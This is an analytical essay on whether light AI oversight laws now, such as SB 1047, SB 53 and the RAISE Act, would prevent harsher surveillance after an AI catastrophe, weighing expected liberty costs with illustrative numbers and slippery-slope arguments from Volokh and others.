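# Does modest AI oversight now prevent harsher surveillance after an AI catastrophe?

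## The argument and the measures it compares

Some AI safety advocates argue that light rules on AI companies now are the best protection for civil liberties, because a disaster in an unregulated industry would lead to emergency measures far more intrusive than anything legislators currently propose. Critics answer that the same reasoning would justify each further control.

AI safety here means the effort to keep advanced AI from doing harm on a very large scale. Its advocates worry about a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid, or a system that its own developers can no longer control. Most of the policy debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a few companies build at great expense.

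People on both sides stretch the main terms, so this report defines them. *Modest oversight* means requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo outside audits, but not to get permission before they build or release AI systems. *Surveillance* means collecting information about what people do, say or compute. Inspecting a company that builds AI is not surveillance in this sense, even if the company finds it unwelcome.

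*Emergency powers* are powers that a government takes or activates in a crisis and that bypass the ordinary process of making and applying law. A harsh statute that a legislature passes in the usual way, even a week after a disaster, is not an emergency power, though it may do as much damage. The distinction can be harder to draw when AI legislation is drafted in advance and held until a crisis makes it politically possible to pass, as The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) advocates.

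A *ratchet* is the pattern in which government power grows in a crisis and afterwards only partly recedes. If a harsh response to a disaster follows this pattern, some of the lost liberty does not return when the emergency ends. The advocates' argument relies heavily on this lasting loss.

### Why AI safety brings surveillance to mind

The suspicion comes from the nature of the threat. If one person with a capable model could start a pandemic, a government trying to prevent it would have to find that person beforehand, which it could hardly do without monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong. It couldn't identify the person by their equipment, because chips that can train or run a dangerous model are also used for ordinary commercial and scientific work. A rule about who may use these chips in bulk therefore first requires a record of who is using them.

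Banks keep records of this kind under "know your customer" rules, which require them to identify their clients, and safety advocates have borrowed the idea for computing. SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that did not become law, included such rules for data centres. The policy writer Dean Ball pointed this out in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* and added that hardly anyone had publicly debated the rules.

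Open-weight models make the problem harder because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models, alter them and strip out their safeguards. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, compares releasing the next generation of such models to handing a weapon to billions of people. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster, he argues that nobody can stop software from spreading, so the only remedy is a safety lock that manufacturers build into the chip and nobody can remove. Such a lock need not report to anyone, so it may not be surveillance in the strict sense, but it would limit what people can compute on their own machines.

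Some proposals go further and would put the world's computing power under central control. Opponents fear this would enable whoever controls it to make an authoritarian state permanent. Jeremy Howard makes a related complaint about model licensing and surveillance in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. A writer in New Humanist worries less about any particular scheme than about fear of AI itself, because frightened democracies resort to emergency powers.

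### Where the advocates' reply comes from

The advocates accept most of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a catastrophe becomes more likely if the industry stays without rules. When it comes, a frightened government will act within days, using whatever powers are available. Those powers will reach ordinary people, because anyone with enough computing power will look like a possible culprit, and some will outlast the emergency. They conclude that anyone who cares about privacy should prefer a few duties on a few large companies today.

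That is the argument in its full form. The people whom its supporters can cite for it mostly said something narrower.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors discussed bioterrorism and the deliberate release of AI systems to cause havoc, and warned that governments could respond with intense surveillance and by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few. At worst, they wrote, this "overcorrection" could end in entrenched totalitarian rule. They expected such a regime to last because AI could watch everyone with far fewer willing officials than dictatorships have needed. Many dictatorships have also been vulnerable when the dictator died, whereas an AI system would be hard to destroy.

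Of the four sources, only this one discusses surveillance, and it doesn't make the full argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear surveillance as a response to the risk itself, even if no catastrophe has happened. They don't claim that light rules would prevent it, and they recommend much stricter ones: identity checks on customers who want access to dangerous systems, controls on computing hardware, legal liability for developers, and proof of minimal risk before anyone publishes a model's weights. They do want governments to limit monitoring to the minimum that makes the risk negligible and to make it useless for suppressing dissent. That minimum depends on the size of the risk, which is what everyone disagrees about.

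In October 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in spring 2026. It warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing the risks. Its proposal was close to modest oversight. Companies would have to publish their safety policies and the results of their risk evaluations, and some mechanism would check that these statements were true. The law would also give companies a reason to write strong policies, since they could otherwise publish very weak ones. Anthropic asked that the rules be "as surgical as possible". The company, which would be subject to such rules, was comparing good and bad regulation of AI companies. It did not discuss emergency powers or the monitoring of citizens.

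The third strand comes from the debate over SB 1047. The bill would have applied to companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it mainly required companies to write a safety plan and follow it, and prescribed no particular safety measure. Late amendments dropped a proposed new state division for oversight and gave enforcement to California's attorney general. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the attorney general could have sought damages, court orders and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm to a person or property, civil penalties. Prominent AI researchers who backed the bill called it "remarkably light-touch" in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). Ball called it sweeping, taking into account its liability rules, auditing regime and customer checks.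 By the definition above, most of SB 1047 was modest oversight, but the customer checks were a small element of surveillance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but affirmed its safety aims, the Carnegie Endowment reported. In his veto message, which Strange Loop Canon reproduced, he accepted the advocates' main premise that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

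Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, collected reactions from other supporters and described some as "maybe slightly threatening". They often argued that some regulation was inevitable, that moderates friendly to Silicon Valley had designed this bill, and that people hostile to technology would design the next one, which would be much worse for the industry. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about AI catastrophe should join the unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one omnibus bill. Ball called this a "revenge arc" and proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits or whistleblower protection, each of which might pass by itself. Alexander was unconvinced, replying that supporters had already watered the bill down and the industry had fought it just as hard.

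Some people who made the prediction did not mean it as a threat. A supporter of the bill writing in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* urged both camps to cooperate "before something far worse fills the void". An opponent who was scathing about most of the bill's supporters gave a similar warning in Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*. But the mechanism Alexander's allies had in mind was a broader and angrier coalition, which did not require a disaster. California's next law on frontier models, SB 53, was also milder than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it requires published safety plans and incident reports but leaves out SB 1047's audits and customer checks.

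In February 2026 Russell told NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, that the head of one leading AI company had privately described a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. He repeated the story that summer on a podcast with the historian Nils Gilman. According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell said there that the executive expected no intervention before such a disaster and thought the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible one. Russell has not named the executive. Asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, he suggested an attack that freezes a country's financial system for weeks, with deaths among people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. Russell put the toll of the original accident at about four thousand lives and a trillion of today's dollars, according to Gilman's *Waiting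 for the AI Chernobyl*.

The executive's remark does little to support the argument about liberty. He was predicting when governments would act, and he welcomed that action. Someone could agree with him entirely and still think the rules adopted after a Chernobyl-like AI disaster would be reasonable.

Anthropic and the supporters of SB 1047 predict bad regulation, Russell's executive predicts late regulation, and only Hendrycks and his co-authors predict surveillance. These claims need different evidence. A clumsy licensing law passed in a panic would hurt AI companies and perhaps the people who wanted their products, while a programme that reads private conversations with chatbots would hurt people who had no part in building AI. It is not very hard to show that disasters produce clumsy laws, but that leaves open whether they also produce surveillance.

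### From safety plans to seizure

The measures in dispute run from mild to severe. The table puts them in rough order, with an example of each.

| Measure | Example, in law or proposed | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers |
| Annual outside audits | Illinois's SB 315 | The largest developers |
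| A regulator's power to inspect and fine | The European Union's AI Act | Developers |
| A licence before release | Russell's comparison with aeroplanes and medicines | Developers, and users who wait longer |
| A ban on new open-weight models | In a conditional form: proof of minimal risk before publication | Developers, and anyone who runs models on their own machine |
| Monitoring of private computing or conversations | Customer checks at data centres, at the mild end | Individuals and the businesses that serve them |
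| Seizure of a company | The nearest case is the US government's blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 | Owners and staff, and possibly the public |

The mildest duties are already law in two large states. California gives companies fifteen days to report a serious incident. The Progressive criticises that delay and the lack of any public body able to step in. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 1047, was first written for developers that spend over $100 million on training, and it centres on a safety plan. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Neither law requires developers to obtain permission for anything.

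Audits add an outside check on whether the company follows its plan. They still count as modest oversight because the auditor examines the company, and the company may still release its model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further by giving the European Commission power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. A firm could reasonably call these powers burdensome, but the state still uses them to oversee the firm.

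Modest oversight ends at licensing, because the developer then needs approval before it can release a system. Russell argued for licensing in September 2026. He said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that an aeroplane maker may not put passengers in a plane until it meets the safety requirements, and that an AI maker should likewise have to show that its system has the necessary safety properties. He had earlier told Gilman that the White House was quietly discussing with the major laboratories a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A government can also block a release without a licensing law. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that in June 2026 the US government used its export-control authority to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable model, and the company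 shut off access for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans.

A ban on releasing new open-weight models would start to shift the burden from firms to individuals. It would legally bind only developers who want to publish, but a student or small company that would have run the model privately would have to use a hosted service, where the provider can log what they type. Older models would also stay in circulation, and any attempt to deal with those would involve controlling what people keep or run on their own computers.

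The important differences between monitoring measures are how many people they cover and whether the government needs a particular reason to look at any one of them. Asking a data centre to identify customers who rent computing power on a very large scale would affect few private people, while scanning what everyone asks a chatbot would affect hundreds of millions. Both count as surveillance, and an argument that treats them as the same can make the mild one look sinister or the severe one look routine.

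Seizure is at the far end of the range because it leaves the company nothing to decide. The closest real case, in early 2026, was unrelated to any catastrophe. Ball, who had by then served in the White House and drafted its AI Action Plan, described it to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and kill targets without human involvement. When the department sought to renegotiate, Anthropic insisted on keeping both limits. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies, such as Huawei, that it regards as under Chinese state control. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude, though it was not yet clear whether this applied to all their work or only their work for the department.

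The case complicates the column on burdens. The company's own contract was one of the limits on a government's access to a tool for mass surveillance, so pressure on the company was also pressure on that limit. A measure against a company normally leaves private people alone, which lets the advocates present modest oversight as a small burden on liberty.

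## The argument as a comparison of expected costs to liberty

Even if modest oversight costs private people very little, the advocates need more than that. Their argument has five premises:

1. Without oversight, there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. The government's response would cost people a great deal of liberty, and some of the loss would last.
3. Modest oversight would make the catastrophe less likely, or the response to it less intrusive, or both.
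4. The oversight itself would cost little liberty.
5. It would be unlikely to grow into much stronger controls, or the growth would do little harm.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. If oversight made a catastrophe only very slightly less likely, even the small loss of liberty it causes might be too much. So the argument depends on amounts, and it helps to write them down.

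Let p₀ be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, say ten years, without oversight, and p₁ the chance with it. H₀ is the loss of liberty in the response if there was no oversight beforehand, and H₁ the loss if there was. The oversight itself costs m. There is a chance g that it grows into stronger controls without any catastrophe, and G is the further loss if it does. All the losses are in the same unit and include whatever outlasts the emergency. On liberty grounds alone, oversight is the better choice if

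p₀·H₀ − p₁·H₁ > m + g·G

The left side is the expected loss that oversight avoids, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes. Adding and subtracting p₁·H₀ splits the left side in two:

p₀·H₀ − p₁·H₁ = (p₀ − p₁)·H₀ + p₁·(H₀ − H₁)

The term (p₀ − p₁)·H₀ is the *prevention effect*, which is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the liberty that people would have lost because of it. The term p₁·(H₀ − H₁) is the *softening effect*, which is how much gentler the response to a catastrophe becomes, multiplied by the chance that one happens despite the oversight. The term g·G, on the other side of the inequality, is the *growth effect*.

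An advocate who thinks light rules would do little to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to argue that they would make the surveillance that follows one less harsh. This is awkward because the rules would have to be useful after they had failed to stop a disaster.

### An invented example

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers only illustrate the comparison. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent without oversight and 15 per cent with it. Suppose also that the response to a catastrophe would cause a loss of liberty of 100 without prior oversight and 80 with it. The oversight itself causes a loss of 2, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it expands and causes a further loss of 30.

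The prevention effect is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the softening effect is 0.15 × 20 = 3, for a total gain of 8. The expected loss of liberty from oversight itself is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5, so the net gain is 3. The table changes some of the assumptions but keeps p₀ = 0.20, H₀ = 100, m = 2 and G = 30.

| Case | p₁ | H₁ | g | Prevention | Softening | Total gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
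| Starting assumptions | 0.15 | 80 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | Wins by 3 |
| Growth twice as likely | 0.15 | 80 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | Breaks even |
| Prevention without softening | 0.15 | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Breaks even |
| Softening without prevention | 0.20 | 80 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Fails by 1 |
| Weak prevention, no softening | 0.18 | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Fails by 3 |

None of these changes is outlandish. A critic who puts the chance of growth at 25 per cent and an advocate who puts it at 10 per cent would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else. In the last case, the argument fails even with no chance of growth, because the gain of 2 only equals the oversight's own cost to liberty.

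The result also depends on the initial probability of a catastrophe, p₀. Suppose oversight always removes a quarter of the risk and the other numbers stay as they were at the start. The gain is then 40 times p₀, which equals the cost of 5 when p₀ is 12.5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent gets a gain of only 2, and would have to think the response two and a half times as damaging for the gain to match the cost. This is a problem for the advocates, because the civil libertarians they are trying to persuade include people who doubt that a catastrophe is likely.

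### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality tests only whether oversight is expected to prevent more loss of liberty than it causes. Its largest omission is loss of life. Most people who worry about an engineered pandemic worry far more about the deaths than about the surveillance that might follow, and oversight that failed this test could still be well worth having because it saved lives.

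The comparison also adds up losses that fall on different people. A few companies bear most of m, while H₀ could fall on millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. Some libertarians will give a developer's freedom to publish a model as much weight as a citizen's privacy, and others will give that freedom almost no weight.

H₀ is also an average over very different responses, from a few months of extra checks to the entrenched totalitarian rule that Hendrycks and his co-authors feared as the worst case. If most of the average comes from a small chance of permanent tyranny, the argument depends on whether safety plans and audits would make that outcome less likely. They might do a lot to moderate an ordinary government's reaction without restraining a government that wanted a pretext.

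Finally, G and H₁ overlap. If oversight has already grown into strong controls when a catastrophe comes, the government can't impose the same controls again, so the inequality counts some of the loss twice. If growth and catastrophe are independent, the error in the starting example is small, because the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.5 per cent, and the double counting is at most 0.45. But they may well not be independent. Stronger controls might prevent more catastrophes. They would also create records and trained staff that a frightened government could use against the public, which would raise H₁. An advocate who assumes that oversight softens the response also assumes that it will not have grown in this way.

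### Why oversight might soften the response

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI make the fullest case for a softening effect. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Some of their proposals are modest oversight, and the rest are work for the government itself, such as hiring experts, testing models and setting up secure ways for agencies to share what they learn.

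Winter and Bullock's main reason is that competent institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, they argue, it will probably be too late to act proportionately. It may then regulate too harshly, or so badly that it harms the industry without helping the public. The better informed a government is, they write, the "less heavy-handed its response in such emergency situations will have to be".

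Suppose investigators trace an attack to one company's model. Officials could order the company to withdraw that model if they already received incident reports and had staff able to understand them. If they knew nothing about the industry, they might shut every large data centre because they could not tell which ones mattered.

But the advocates need a stronger claim than "will have to be." Although better information allows a less intrusive response to work, a frightened government may still choose a harsher one. Winter and Bullock cite no historical case in which a well-informed government reacted more gently. The information would also mostly concern developers. Their safety plans would be little help in finding an attacker who ran an altered open-weight model on a private machine, and the pressure to search everyone's computers would remain.

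Winter and Bullock have a stronger case that the cost m is small. They point to a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, which the government abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

They are more guarded about the growth of government power. They concede that a government with more capacity to regulate may be quicker to find reasons for using it, and that they can't promise nobody will abuse new powers. They answer that elected branches should supervise the regulators, and that hiring experts and collecting reports give officials little power to coerce anyone. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the blacklisting of Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. Yet a government might need to do some of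 the same things in a real emergency, such as cutting off a company or forcing it to change a model.

Winter and Bullock also recommend letting an agency update the definition of a covered model without a new statute. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have become outdated quickly. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. A law with a fixed threshold can therefore stop covering dangerous models, and p₁ then rises back towards p₀. Agency updates would help prevent this, but they also make growth more likely, because an agency that can extend the rules without a vote can extend them further than the legislature intended. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off and would limit the risk by keeping the agency's authority narrow.

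Restating the case in AI Frontiers that July, Bullock (2026) wrote that if public demand for regulation surges, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly. Like Anthropic's warning about knee-jerk regulation, this concerns companies rather than private people. The longer essay comes closer to the liberty argument when it discusses a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will ban private work on the most powerful systems and take over their development in a crash programme. Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government is more likely to do this because it will have no other good options.

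Leicht's essay *Locked Down* (August 2026) also calls for early legislation, but mainly to protect Congress's role. He dislikes government control of AI and would accept a good deal more misuse if that let more of the world use the best models. He still thinks control is coming, because the security risks are real and officials will not tolerate them. In his account, the US executive is already expanding its control without a statute by pressuring companies, which comply because they fear something worse. After each shock, officials overreach and protests force them to retreat part of the way, but some of the new control stays, so the ratchet moves in many small steps.

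Leicht argues that when Congress acts late, or in reaction to events, it has often given more power to the executive. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed in the weeks after the September 2001 attacks. He would rather have a minimal law soon than a better one after the midterm elections, because the executive will gather more power while Congress waits. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that gives a role to independent evaluators. If those evaluators become better than the intelligence agencies at testing models, officials will find it harder to argue that only the agencies can do it.

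One example can't show how often late legislation has this effect. The argument also supports some kinds of modest oversight more than others. A statute restrains the executive if it forbids something or gives a task to someone the president doesn't control. A state law that makes companies publish safety plans does neither, and a president could ignore it in an emergency. Leicht claims only that good policy can make the response somewhat less harsh.

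If Leicht is right about the present, though, the inequality is missing a term. It includes growth in controls only when oversight is in place, but he expects controls to grow anyway. Only the *extra* growth that oversight causes should then count against it. Suppose the expected loss from growth is 3 with or without oversight. These losses cancel, so the expected loss from oversight falls from 5 to 2, and the last case in the table, which failed by 3, would break even. Critics who expect government power to grow after every incident can't also assume that it would stay the same without an oversight law.

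Supporters of early rules can also cite the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that only a crisis produces real change, and that when it comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". On this view, a legislature that has to act within a week will use whatever is ready. If a moderate system of audits and incident reports already exists, legislators can extend it. Otherwise they may adopt a plan for universal monitoring that somebody drafted years ago for another purpose.

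Friedman opposed the growth of government. He wanted to keep alternatives to existing policies available until they became politically possible, and most of his alternatives would have made the state smaller. But his remark applies equally to every available idea, including the harsh ones. It also concerns ideas, which don't have to be enacted in advance. A well-drafted bill might serve a panicked legislature as well as a working statute would, without restricting liberty in the meantime. An existing system does have the advantage that officials know how to run it, but that is Winter and Bullock's argument rather than Friedman's. Friedman's own ideas had also had only modest success by 1982. Of fourteen government activities he had listed as unjustified, only the military draft had ended.

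### Restraint that forestalls stricter law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain more precisely, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, how early restraint can prevent a harsher law. Consumers who want a law against pollution have to organise and campaign for it, and they will only do so if they expect the law to be worth the effort. An industry can prevent a campaign by voluntarily cutting pollution just enough that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies that effort.

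Suppose a campaign for a strict law would cost the public 10 and the law would bring benefits of 15. The public would campaign. If companies voluntarily provide benefits of 6, however, the law would add only 9, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The companies spend money on cleaner production but avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and his co-authors adapted this from theories of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. Unlike such a firm, an industry deters the public from entering politics by making the public better off.

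They tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growing membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases.

This evidence indicates that companies restrain themselves when they expect a law, but not that their restraint prevents the law. Companies may also have cut pollution for other reasons, such as to get fewer inspections, reduce their legal liability or lower the risk of boycotts (Innes and Sam 2008). A growing conservation movement could make both boycotts and legislation more likely, so it is hard to separate these motives using membership figures alone.

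In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for strict regulation. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme by companies and asked again. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support in all three groups.

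Malhotra (2019) wrote in a summary for Stanford's business school that the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. The programmes promised containers with either 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and either half the industry or all of it joined. In simulations based on the work, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when every company made the weaker promise, and 4 per cent when every company made the stronger one. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work. For AI, the result suggests that light duties on every large developer could satisfy much of the demand for stricter rules even if they did little for safety and left p₁ almost equal to p₀ in the inequality.

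It is doubtful that any of this applies to a government's response after a catastrophe. In the model, restraint works because campaigning has a high cost. After a disaster, the public is already focused on the issue and politicians compete to act, so that cost falls sharply. If it fell from 10 to 2 in the example above, a law worth 9 would be well worth demanding again, and fear would probably make people value it more. An executive with emergency powers may not wait for a campaign.

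The disaster would also be evidence that the earlier restraint had failed. People in the packaging experiments judged voluntary programmes in calm conditions, with no recent disaster to count against them. The law those companies were trying to avoid would have put tighter limits on the same companies, whereas surveillance after an AI attack would be aimed at finding attackers. Auditing a developer wouldn't satisfy a public that wants the police to find the attackers.

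So this research has more to do with the growth effect than with the softening effect, because it describes ordinary times, when modest restraint can leave people content enough not to press for more. If legal duties work the same way as voluntary ones, modest oversight could make further controls less likely as long as no catastrophe occurs. Halving g in the starting example would reduce the cost of oversight from 5 to 3.5. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper in the Review of Economic Studies, has a related result. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Someone worried about creeping state power might welcome the delay if the postponed rules would not have prevented the catastrophe.

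## The critics' case that the argument has no stopping point

Critics of the liberty argument doubt that modest rules would satisfy anyone for long, because the reasoning behind the first rule can be used again after legislators adopt it. Suppose a state requires safety plans and outside audits. Some chance of a catastrophe remains, and with it the prospect of harsh emergency measures. An advocate can then argue that a slightly stronger rule today would restrict liberty less than those measures would. Because the risk never falls to zero, advocates could keep repeating this argument, perhaps for a licensing system, then a ban on new open-weight models, then a register of everyone who owns powerful chips.

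Supporters could propose each step sincerely, in response to a real danger, and each would look small compared with the emergency powers they hoped to avoid.

### When the reasoning stops by itself

A remaining risk justifies another control only if that control would remove enough of the risk to outweigh its downsides. If we leave out the softening and growth effects, the control's prevention effect has to be larger than the loss of liberty the control itself causes.

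Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and each control removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The table shows the gain from each control when H, the liberty lost in the emergency response, is 100 and when it is 1,000. It also shows the liberty lost to each control in two cases, one where the loss stays at 2 and one where it doubles each time because the controls become more intrusive.

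| Control | Risk before and after | Gain if H = 100 | Gain if H = 1,000 | Constant cost | Doubling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 15% | 5 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 15% to 11.3% | 3.8 | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 11.3% to 8.4% | 2.8 | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 8.4% to 6.3% | 2.1 | 21 | 2 | 16 |
| Fifth | 6.3% to 4.7% | 1.6 | 16 | 2 | 32 |

If H is 100 and each control adds the same burden, the first four controls are worth having and the fifth is not. If the burden doubles with each control, only the first is worth having. So when each added control brings less benefit and a greater burden, the advocates' reasoning may justify only a few controls.

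The argument justifies more controls if the response to a catastrophe would be harsher. If H is 1,000, it justifies four controls at the doubling cost and twelve at the constant cost. Nobody can measure H, so an advocate who wants one more control can justify it by imagining a harsher response. More capable models could also push the risk back up. With H at 100, if a new generation returned the risk from 15 to 20 per cent after the first control, the second would gain 5 instead of 3.8, enough to justify a cost of 4.

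The argument still has a limit, because all the controls together can't save more liberty than people would be expected to lose without them, which is 20 in this example when H is 100. Even if a catastrophe were certain, there would be no gain from controls that took away as much liberty as the emergency response. Nobody can use this argument to justify monitoring everyone in order to prevent a government from doing the same, unless they think the government's monitoring would be worse or last longer.

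But the ceiling applies only when nothing but liberty is at stake. If lives count too, and a catastrophe could kill nearly everyone, a small reduction in risk might justify a very intrusive control. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against someone who defends the first rule because it protects liberty and the fifth because it protects lives.

### How a first rule makes a second more likely

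The calculation above treats every decision as if the same careful person made it. In politics, the people who vote for the first control may have no say over the second. The law professor Eugene Volokh builds on this fact in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), where he defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that *other people* will bring about B, which you oppose. Being able to draw a clear line between A and B doesn't help if those people would rather draw it on the far side of B. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that the first step only has to make the later one more likely, not inevitable.

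One way this happens is that the first step makes the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. Of those who want cameras of either kind, 30 per cent also think them too expensive. The full system would therefore get only 42 per cent of the vote, but plain cameras get 56 per cent, and the town installs them. Once the money is spent, the objection about expense disappears and the full system passes with 60 per cent. The people who wanted plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they like least, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

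Information can also make a later restriction easier to enforce. Volokh's main example is a gun register. If the legislature later bans guns, the police can use the register to find whose homes to search, and it may also give a judge legal grounds to issue the warrants. A register of people who rent or own powerful chips could help enforce a later ban on some kinds of computing. A published safety plan contains no such list, which is a good reason to treat the customer checks in SB 1047 differently from its safety plans.

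A second mechanism starts when people evade the first rule. Volokh gives a hypothetical example in which changing the law takes 55 per cent of the vote. A strict ban on marijuana would get only 50 per cent, but a weakly enforced ban gets 60 per cent and passes. Many people then ignore it, and some voters who would have kept the drug legal decide that open contempt for the law is worse than strict enforcement. With their support, the strict version also gets 60 per cent. A ban on new open-weight models could easily follow this course, because such models are simple to copy and download from abroad. Voters who thought the ban slightly foolish might still back searches of computers once many people were openly ignoring it.

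Unequal treatment can also lead people to support expanding a policy they oppose. Volokh suggests that some people who oppose all school vouchers would still rather extend them to religious schools than see the state exclude those schools. Similarly, an AI law that covers only developers with very large training budgets is open to the objection that a cheaper model can be just as dangerous. Legislators who never wanted audits might then vote to audit all developers because that seems fairer than auditing a few.

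A law can also change people's views. Most voters have no time to study a technical question, so they may assume that a rule exists because experts found a good reason for it. Volokh expects this to happen more when a subject is complicated and few people feel strongly about it, as is true of much of AI policy. People also tend to remember the rule and forget its limits. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed no warrant to collect the phone numbers someone had dialled, partly because callers knew that the phone company recorded them. When Congress debated tracking internet use in 2001, both sides mostly took the ruling for granted, and the discussion left out that part of its reasoning. A duty on large companies to report dangerous incidents might similarly lead people to believe that anyone who runs a powerful model owes the government a report.

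A new rule also changes which proposals seem moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants preferred a mid-range camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, participants chose the mid-range model over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, licensing is the extreme option before any AI law exists, but after a few years of audits it may be the compromise between audits and a government takeover.

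Several of Volokh's other mechanisms depend on inattention or mistakes. Newspapers will cover the first law on frontier models, but probably not a later amendment to its definition of a covered model. Voters may also credit a law with results it did not produce. This is a particular problem when disasters are rare, because several quiet years would be likely whether or not the audits worked. Officials could extend the rules after quiet years, taking them as proof of success, or after a disaster, concluding that the rules had been too weak.

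New rules also create groups that want more of them. Volokh gives the example of a new agency's staff, and an AI law could add firms that sell audits. Finally, a victory can make the winning side look stronger. After the House of Representatives passed a gun-control bill in 1991, supporters said they had broken the gun lobby's hold on Congress and began discussing further measures. The same effect can help opponents of regulation, as in California, where a milder law followed the veto of SB 1047.

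These mechanisms explain how growth could happen, but not how often it does. Most of Volokh's numbers are hypothetical, and he calls for historical and statistical research to test his ideas. He lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which involve lower costs. He also focuses on legislatures and courts, but the US executive has taken some of the strongest measures against AI companies without a new statute.

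The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives a good example of a reassurance that failed. It quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that her commission's restrictions on cigarette machines were not a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later enacted such a ban, including in restaurants and taverns. Her sincerity would not have prevented the ban if other people, or the same people some years later, wanted to go further.

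The advocates of modest oversight can also use Volokh's framework. In a footnote to the full article, Volokh accepts that refusing the first step may itself lead to the feared outcome, for instance through a backlash against people who seemed too stubborn to compromise. This is very close to the advocates' claim, in which a disaster sets off the backlash. Since either choice may lead to harsher surveillance, the critics have to show that oversight makes it more likely than doing nothing would.

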